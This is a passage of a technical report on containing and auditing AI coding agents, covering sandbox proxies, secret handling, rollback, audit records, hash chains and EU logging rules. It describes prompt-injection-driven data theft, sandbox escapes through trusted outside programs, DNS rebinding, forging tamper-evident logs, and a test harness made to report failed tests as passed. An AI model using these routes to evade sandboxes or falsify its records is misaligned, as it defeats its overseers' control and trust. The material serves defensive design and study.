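Despite these gaps, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). That could reduce approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully or how much harm the sandbox prevented.

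### Network access and secrets

A sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with free network access can send out any secret it can read, and that an agent that can change files outside the sandbox may be able to escape and get network access.

Claude Code's sandbox sends all network traffic through a proxy that runs outside it. The proxy allows or refuses a connection based on its hostname and does not decrypt the contents, so it can't detect which account a request uses or what the request does. Codex's proxy also filters connections using a list of hosts, but it is off by default. A user who turns on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

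Hostnames also create a check-to-use race. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker can make a name resolve to a public address when the proxy checks it and to a private one when the connection opens. Codex refuses names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. Connecting to the numeric address that the proxy checked removes the race, much as a file tool avoids one by using the descriptor it inspected. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers can answer name lookups, because lookups can carry data out.

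The safest place for a secret is outside the sandbox, since an agent can't reveal a password it never receives. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token:

1. The Git program in the sandbox connects to the proxy with a credential of limited scope.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request, for example that a push goes only to the configured branch.
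3. The proxy adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

An agent compromised by prompt injection can still push bad code to that branch, but it can't copy the token or use it on another repository. The proxy could become a confused deputy, so it has to enforce its rules strictly. The proxy in Docker Sandboxes failed to do this.

Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts. A setup phase can use them, for example to install private packages. The agent then works without them and, by default, without network access. This is simpler than a proxy, but it doesn't work for tasks where the agent needs a secret later. It also fails to protect a secret that the setup script leaves in a file.

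### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good locations | Required | Stops data from leaving and an attacker from controlling the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Some files elsewhere run automatically or determine where programs send data |
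| Block all writes to agent settings and extensions | Required | Hooks and MCP startup commands often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and makes the machine harder to explore |
| Sandbox the whole development environment, if possible under its own account | Recommended | Covers hooks, tool servers and other programs that a command sandbox leaves out |
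| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Keeps a kernel bug in the sandbox from affecting the host |
| Ask again for every exception to the isolation rules | Recommended | A later use may do something different |
| Supply secrets through a separate mechanism | Recommended | Keeps them away from the agent |
| Limit how long a sandbox is kept | Recommended | Prevents a buildup of code and secrets |

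The order of priorities is sensible, with one exception. Blocking reads should be mandatory wherever the agent has any network access, because a permitted destination can receive whatever the agent has read. Claude Code's default read access is too wide by this standard.

The rule on settings files is hard to enforce completely. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to several sensitive files in the project, including Git hooks and the list of MCP servers. But on Linux it lists the protected files only once, at launch, and does not cover repositories that the agent creates or copies later. A user has to review those repositories after an unattended run.

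### Staging and rollback

A sandbox with a writable workspace leaves that workspace exposed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the incidents and demonstrated exploits involved harm outside the project, which means much of the damage happened inside it. Of the reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

The same study presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

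1. When a command opens a file for writing, YoloFS makes a copy and sends the writes there. The original stays as it was.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the changes look wrong.
4. If a command tries to read a sensitive path, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.
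5. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot do either.

YoloFS keeps the current state separate from the history, so additional snapshots do not slow ordinary file access. In single-threaded tests, its speed stayed within 2% of the underlying file system's.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behavior, but they remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99%, compared with 98% without it.

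The hidden damage in these tests was easy to notice because it was mostly deleted or overwritten files in projects of 10 to 41 lines. The agent and the user would both find it much harder to notice a small malicious edit among hundreds of legitimate ones. Software answered the permission prompts, so the study doesn't show how well people would review the staged changes.

Restoring files can also leave them inconsistent with a running program's memory, which may still refer to a file that no longer exists. DeltaBox (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves a sandbox's files and its processes' memory together, and copies only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the paper's test workload, an average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, during which the model is generating text, and a rollback averages 1.86 milliseconds.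 E2B, an existing sandbox service that Dong and colleagues ran on their own machines, took 1,072 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 425 for a rollback. They built DeltaBox for training agents and for letting agents explore many solutions, but it is fast enough for an operator to save a checkpoint before almost every tool call.

A snapshot only helps if something triggers the rollback. The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) copies the workspace before a command that might change it and restores the copy if the command reports an error. This repairs a half-finished installation, but a command that successfully deletes the wrong files reports no error, so the deletion stays. Yan's system relies on a denylist to stop destructive commands, and Chen and Lin found such lists fragile.

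Yan's prototype blocked all 20 forbidden commands and reversed all 20 failures in its tests. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. Yan reports that the sandbox adds a 14.5% delay, but the reported times, 4.69 seconds without it and 6.51 with it, show an increase of about 39%.

### Messages and payments

Rollback restores only what the sandbox controls. It can't recall an email that has reached the recipient's server or reverse a payment that a bank has accepted. Restoring the agent's files would only erase the local evidence of these actions, and the agent might then repeat them.

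Yan suggests compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. For example, shutting down a cloud server that the agent started by mistake stops further charges, although the charges so far remain. The remedy is weaker for other actions. A payee can refuse to return money, and people who have read an email still know what it said after a second one corrects it. A compensating transaction is also a tool call, so it needs its own permissions and can fail.

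Holding the action back is usually better. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's staged local changes and its pending external effects as one unit that is committed or rolled back together. Similarly, the program that sends the transfers recorded by `pay_invoice` could wait until the operator had reviewed the agent's work. But this doesn't help when the agent needs the reply before it can continue.

### Ways around an intact boundary

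Trusted programs outside a sandbox may later act on files that the agent wrote inside it. Users should treat those files as untrusted input and open them in the same sandbox or review them before any program outside it uses them. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* covers Pillar Security's July 2026 findings on this problem in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws that Pillar reported. Google left two in Antigravity unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit. Google's assessment seems too relaxed, since an attack requires only that a developer trust a malicious repository.

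A virtual machine protects only what its host does not share with it. The operator should share one folder for the task, make it read-only if the agent doesn't need to write, and treat every outside service the agent can call as shared too. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* on a way for Claude Cowork to access files on the user's Mac. Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem. Cowork users can let the agent only read a folder, also write to it, or write but not delete, but Cowork's local MCP servers run on the host, outside these limits.

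If a network rule checks only the address, an agent can use anything the service at that address offers. The rule should therefore also specify which account and which operations the agent may use. Anthropic learned this when a malicious file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the address, and Cowork needs Anthropic's address to work. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic now thinks of each entry on a network allowlist as a grant of capabilities rather than just a destination.

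### The web server's boundary

On the web server, the harness and everything it starts should run in a bubblewrap sandbox under the `agent` account. The root helper runs outside the sandbox as a background service. The original `sudo` arrangement would not work because bubblewrap prevents programs inside the sandbox from gaining extra privileges when they start another program.

Four things need to cross the boundary.

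| What crosses | Why the agent needs it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The error log | To find out what is wrong with the site | Read-only |
| Requests to the helper | Both of its jobs need root | Restart the site, or set the upload limit to a whole number from 1 to 100 |
| The helper's replies | To learn whether a request worked | A few fixed words |
| Requests to the model's provider | The model runs on another company's servers | An outside proxy adds the key and allows only model calls from the operator's account |

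The sandbox hides everything else from the agent except the system programs it needs, which are read-only. It hides the site's configuration and program files, SSH keys and the sockets of other services. The approval records and the wrapper that checks them must also stay outside the sandbox.

The helper's socket needs the most justification because it connects a confined process to a program with root privileges. Docker's socket does the same, but the helper accepts only two kinds of request, while Docker accepts such a wide range that access to its socket can amount to root access.

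Suppose an instruction in the error log takes over the model and every check in the harness fails. The agent can still set a bad upload limit and restart the site up to 12 times an hour, since the helper requires five minutes between restarts. It can also send log entries to the model's provider, which would expose any personal data about visitors in them. If 12 restarts an hour would be too disruptive, the operator can have the helper require approval for each one.

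If the agent also had to run code from strangers, the operator should replace bubblewrap with a small virtual machine. The host's kernel could then report to the helper which virtual machine had connected, but not which account inside it. The agent would need a virtual machine to itself, because any other program in the same one could send the helper the same requests.

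## What should be recorded about a tool call, and when can the record be trusted?

Even inside its sandbox, the web server's agent can set a bad upload limit. Suppose uploads fill the disk one night, and the operator finds the limit is 50 megabytes instead of the usual 20. The operator needs to know who the agent was acting for, what the model had read, which rule allowed the call, what actually ran, and what changed.

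### The fields of a record

The record of a call must include the task and the operator's identity. The identity has to come from the login session, because every call on this server comes from the same account, `agent`. If another agent delegated the task, the record must also include each step of the delegation.

To show what could have influenced the model, the harness can list the sources it added to the model's context and store a digest of the full text it sent.

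To show why the harness allowed a call, the record should include the version of the rule it applied as well as the rule's name, because someone may edit the rule later. If a person approved the call, the record should also include the approval's digest. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation before an email is sent, but the company's authorization server holds no permission for that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat window recorded an event under someone's account.

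The remaining questions require the operation that the helper carried out and the values before and after it. A complete record for the upload limit, with invented values, might look like this:

```
call 7f3a-0042

HARNESS, before the call
  time         2026-10-05 14:02:11.204 UTC
  for          operator "dana", task 118: "find out why uploads fail"
  agent        site-agent 3.2, and the exact model version
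  had read     operator's message; error log, bytes 88120-90344
               digest of all text sent to the model: 5d0c...
  tool         set_upload_limit, definition digest 91be...
  arguments    megabytes = 50
  allowed by   grant 31 (20 to 50 MB, 3 uses), use 2; rules version 17

HELPER, before acting
  time         14:02:11.219
  caller       user ID 998 (agent), as reported by the kernel
  process      31877, started 14:02:11.216
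  operation    replace upload-limit.conf in directory inode 40112
  old value    20 MB, file digest c20e...

HELPER, after acting
  time         14:02:11.231
  result       done
  new value    50 MB, file digest 08b7..., inode 52290

KERNEL
  process 31877, user ID 0: created inode 52290,
  renamed it to upload-limit.conf, success
```

The operator had only asked why uploads were failing, but the call was within the permissions they had granted. The record does not show whether the error log contained an injected instruction, so the operator has to read the relevant part of the log to find out.

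### Three places to record

| Place | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The request, the task, the model's context and the rule | What a shell command does once it starts, and any call that bypasses the harness |
| Helper | The calling account, the resolved operation and the values before and after | The reason for the request, and changes made without the helper |
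| Kernel | Files changed and programs started, by any process it watches | The task, the rule and the tool call, and anything that happens on a remote service |

Linux has two common ways to record events at the kernel. With the built-in Linux audit system, an administrator lists the files or system calls to watch, and the kernel logs each matching event with the process, its user accounts and the result. With eBPF, an administrator loads small programs into the kernel. These programs run when chosen events occur and can collect other details.

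Neither can show who asked for the change. Linux audit normally records the account that first logged in, even after a switch to root. But the helper is a background service that started with the machine, so its events have no login account. A restart is even harder to trace because `systemctl` only sends a request to the system's service manager, which then starts the web application. The kernel therefore records the new process as a descendant of the service manager, with no link to the helper.

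A call identifier connects the records. The harness creates a random one for each call and sends it with the request, and the helper includes it in its own entries. Kernel events don't include the identifier, but the helper uses a new process for each connection, so the process number and start time are enough to find the matching events. The helper could also write the identifier to the Linux audit log, since root programs can write messages there.

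A compromised agent can contact the helper's socket itself and send an old or invented identifier. The helper should therefore accept only identifiers with a fixed length and character set, and add a number of its own. If the helper has an entry that matches nothing in the harness's log, something running as `agent` may have bypassed the harness. A harness entry with no helper entry may mean that the request never arrived or that a log lost an entry. Zhao argues that when a log is missing for the period in question, an auditor should report the matter as undecidable, since a permission absent from the surviving records may still have existed.

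### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines names for many of these fields. It records each operation as a span, a timed record linked to related spans by a shared trace identifier. Its attributes for generative AI include the model's messages, which contain each tool call with its name and identifier. The harness can reuse that identifier as the call identifier.

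The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool-call details and version 1.39 added MCP conventions. Version 1.41 began requiring the name of each tool-execution span to include the tool's name. According to TrueFoundry, version 1.42.0 moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, where their status is "Development". An operator should therefore store the version of the conventions with the records.

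TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the agent fields identify which software ran, while an auditor also needs to know who authorized it and under what limits. The operator has to add fields for the person, the grant and the rule. Monitoring systems often save space by keeping only a sample of spans, which is enough for finding slow requests. But an audit log needs every privileged call, so the helper should write to a separate log that uses the same identifiers.

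### The path requested and the file opened

A log can have its own check-to-use gap. If a file tool logs the requested path and then opens it, someone can redirect a link in between, and the log will name a file the tool never opened. The tool should open the file first, then log the device and inode numbers from the file descriptor. The entry also needs a digest of the contents, because the system reuses inode numbers after files are deleted.

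Recording in the kernel doesn't automatically solve this problem. An eBPF program that reads the path from the calling process's memory when a system call begins is open to the attack Watson used on system call wrappers. The program should run after the kernel has found the file.

### Intent first, outcome afterwards

The helper should log what it is about to do, flush that entry to disk, act, and then log the result. Without the first entry, a crash during a restart would leave no trace of the attempt, and without the second, nobody could tell whether the restart had happened. If the helper cannot write the first entry, for example because the disk is full, it should refuse the request.

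If the record contains an intent but no outcome, the operator has to check the service itself, because the helper may have failed either before acting or just after.

A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, uses a similar pair of records. One identifies the request that a policy authorized, and the other, a "Closure Record", identifies the request the software later sent. Comparing them would show whether the arguments changed in between, but not what the receiving service did.

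### A hash chain with three entries

The harness runs as `agent`, so a command the agent launches may be able to rewrite the harness's log. A safer design sends entries to a logging service that runs under a separate account and accepts new entries but offers no way to change old ones. Linux can also mark a file as append-only, but root can remove the mark. A compromised root helper could therefore alter the log unless copies go to append-only storage on another machine.

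A hash chain makes some changes detectable. Each entry's digest covers the entry's contents and the previous digest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts its chain with the fixed word "GENESIS", and *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes tool calls from a separate machine, also includes a sequence number. Three entries could look like this:

```
h1 = sha256("GENESIS", 1, "set limit to 50: about to start")
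h2 = sha256(h1,        2, "set limit to 50: done")
h3 = sha256(h2,        3, "restart: about to start")
```

If someone changes 50 to 30 in entry 2, the entry no longer matches `h2`. If they also replace `h2` with a new digest, entry 3 no longer matches `h3`, because `h3` covers the old `h2`. But anyone can run SHA-256, so the attacker can recompute `h3` too. A copy of the original `h3` held elsewhere would expose the change.

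| Change to the log | Chain alone | With a copy of `h3` elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 only | Detects it | Detects it |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute `h2` and `h3` | Verifies | Detects it |
| Cut off entry 3 | Verifies | Detects it |
| Cut off a fourth entry, written after the copy | Verifies | Verifies |
| Write a false entry in the first place | Verifies | Verifies |

The time between copies determines how much recent history an attacker can remove unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies such a chain to robots, suggests copying the latest digest after every privileged action in high-risk systems. The web server's helper makes few changes, so its operator can do the same.

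Whether the record can be trusted also depends on who holds it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's systems still requires trust in the operator. Relying on the operator may be acceptable for an internal investigation, but a customer who suspects the operator needs a copy held by another organization.

### False entries with valid digests

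In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the last row of the table. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence to it in 14 others. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs in one of the paper's tests. Dai and colleagues reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

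Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. The best model tested flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

The proposed remedy is a ledger written outside the harness. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record to find anything the record omits or adds. With all rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

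The check did less well in an earlier test, where it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records using the exceptions chosen beforehand. After the researchers added more exceptions, it flagged one. An attacker who knew the rules could also get past the original check by repeating a genuine sentence from the record, although a stricter version stopped this.

A ledger that records only model traffic would not expose a harness that falsifies both its own record and the results it sends to the model. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed tests as passed in both places. The ledger's copy of the conversation contained the same false results, but the test program's exit code revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

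The web server already has most of what such a ledger needs. The proxy outside the sandbox handles every request to the model's provider, so it can log what the model read and which calls it requested. The helper and the kernel can log the actions. Zhao proves, under a simple model, that no sound audit can confirm that every action followed the rules if an action could leave no trace in any independent record. An audit can still show that some action broke the rules if it finds a single well-documented violation.

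### Learning what normal runs look like

Software can also check records while the agent is still working. Few papers study this, and Rashidi's survey puts only one of its 39 papers under execution provenance and auditability. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) presents a system that learns from earlier runs and stops actions that resemble an attack.

1. For each tool call, Agent-Sentry records where every argument came from: the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. These links form a graph of the run.
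2. Eleven hand-written detectors look for patterns in the graph. One gives a warning if the preceding action never came before this one in a harmless run.
3. A search through labeled runs finds combinations of detector results that occurred only in harmless calls, only in attacks, or in both. New calls that match the first group go ahead, and those that match the second are blocked.
4. For unclear cases, Agent-Sentry looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier harmless runs. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model decides whether the action fits the user's request.

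A version with a trained classifier replaces the detectors and their combinations.

The main test used seven simulated agents from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark. Sequeira and Iqbal kept 126 harmless runs and 544 in which an injection had succeeded, then replayed them through the system. The system stopped 94.3% of the successful injections and allowed 95.1% of the harmless runs.

Agent-Sentry stops 4.9% of harmless runs, or 490 in every 10,000. If reviewers spend five minutes on each, that is about 41 hours of work. If 10 further runs contained an injection that would otherwise succeed, Agent-Sentry would catch about nine, so only about one stopped run in 53 would be a real attack. That many false alarms could cause approval fatigue among reviewers too.

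The real review burden is probably higher, because those figures come from a version that the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. When they held some runs back for testing, the system stopped 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, it would stop 1,290 of every 10,000 harmless runs, which would take about 108 hours to review. The sample is also small. One agent had only 11 harmless runs, so changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall rate by 1.3 percentage points.

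The version with a trained classifier did better on a larger set of runs that Sequeira and Iqbal generated with language models. It allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks. But when they trained it on that set and tested it on the original benchmarks, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. An operator should measure how often such a system raises false alarms on their own agent before letting it block anything.

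Agent-Sentry also relies on the model to identify where each argument came from. An injection can influence that output, although Agent-Sentry compares some values with the source text. Taking the sources from an independent log would help. The rule-based version also allows any call that matches none of its learned combinations, so a new kind of attack can pass. Sending unmatched calls to a reviewer would fix this but cause more false alarms.

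### Secrets and personal data

An audit log can become the easiest place to steal a secret, because tool arguments may contain passwords and the model's context may contain visitors' personal data from the error log. The harness should record a secret's label but not its value. The agent shouldn't be able to read the audit log, and reviewers should see only what they need.

The full text sent to the model can go in separate encrypted storage, with only its digest in the chain. A plain digest does not hide a short value such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Mixing a secret key or a random value into the digest prevents this, as long as the attacker can't get that key or value.

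Deleting an entry to protect someone's privacy would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* instead clears the encrypted contents after a set period and keeps the row with its digest and decision. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can recover the contents from the log. The contents also need to be cleared from any backups.

The log may also contain text from an attacker. The logging service should encode line breaks and control characters so that text in one field cannot look like a separate entry or affect a reviewer's terminal. If a model helps review the log, that text can carry a prompt injection, so the model should have no tools that can change anything.

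### Legal duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to products under Annex I. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

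More detailed guidance is still in draft. A September 2026 draft from an IETF working group, called AI Identity Management System, requires tamper-evident audit records. The minimum fields include the requested action but not its arguments, so a record with only these fields could show that the agent changed the upload limit but not the new value. The requirement applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, and it creates no legal duty. Another IETF draft, *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), proposes a signed format for recording an agent's conversations and tool calls.

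Formal standards on AI logging are further along but not finished. As of September 2026, Zhao lists ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, as awaiting approval.

Whether Article 12 covers an agent depends on what the agent does. It probably doesn't cover one that maintains an ordinary website, but it could cover the same software if a company used it to screen job applicants.
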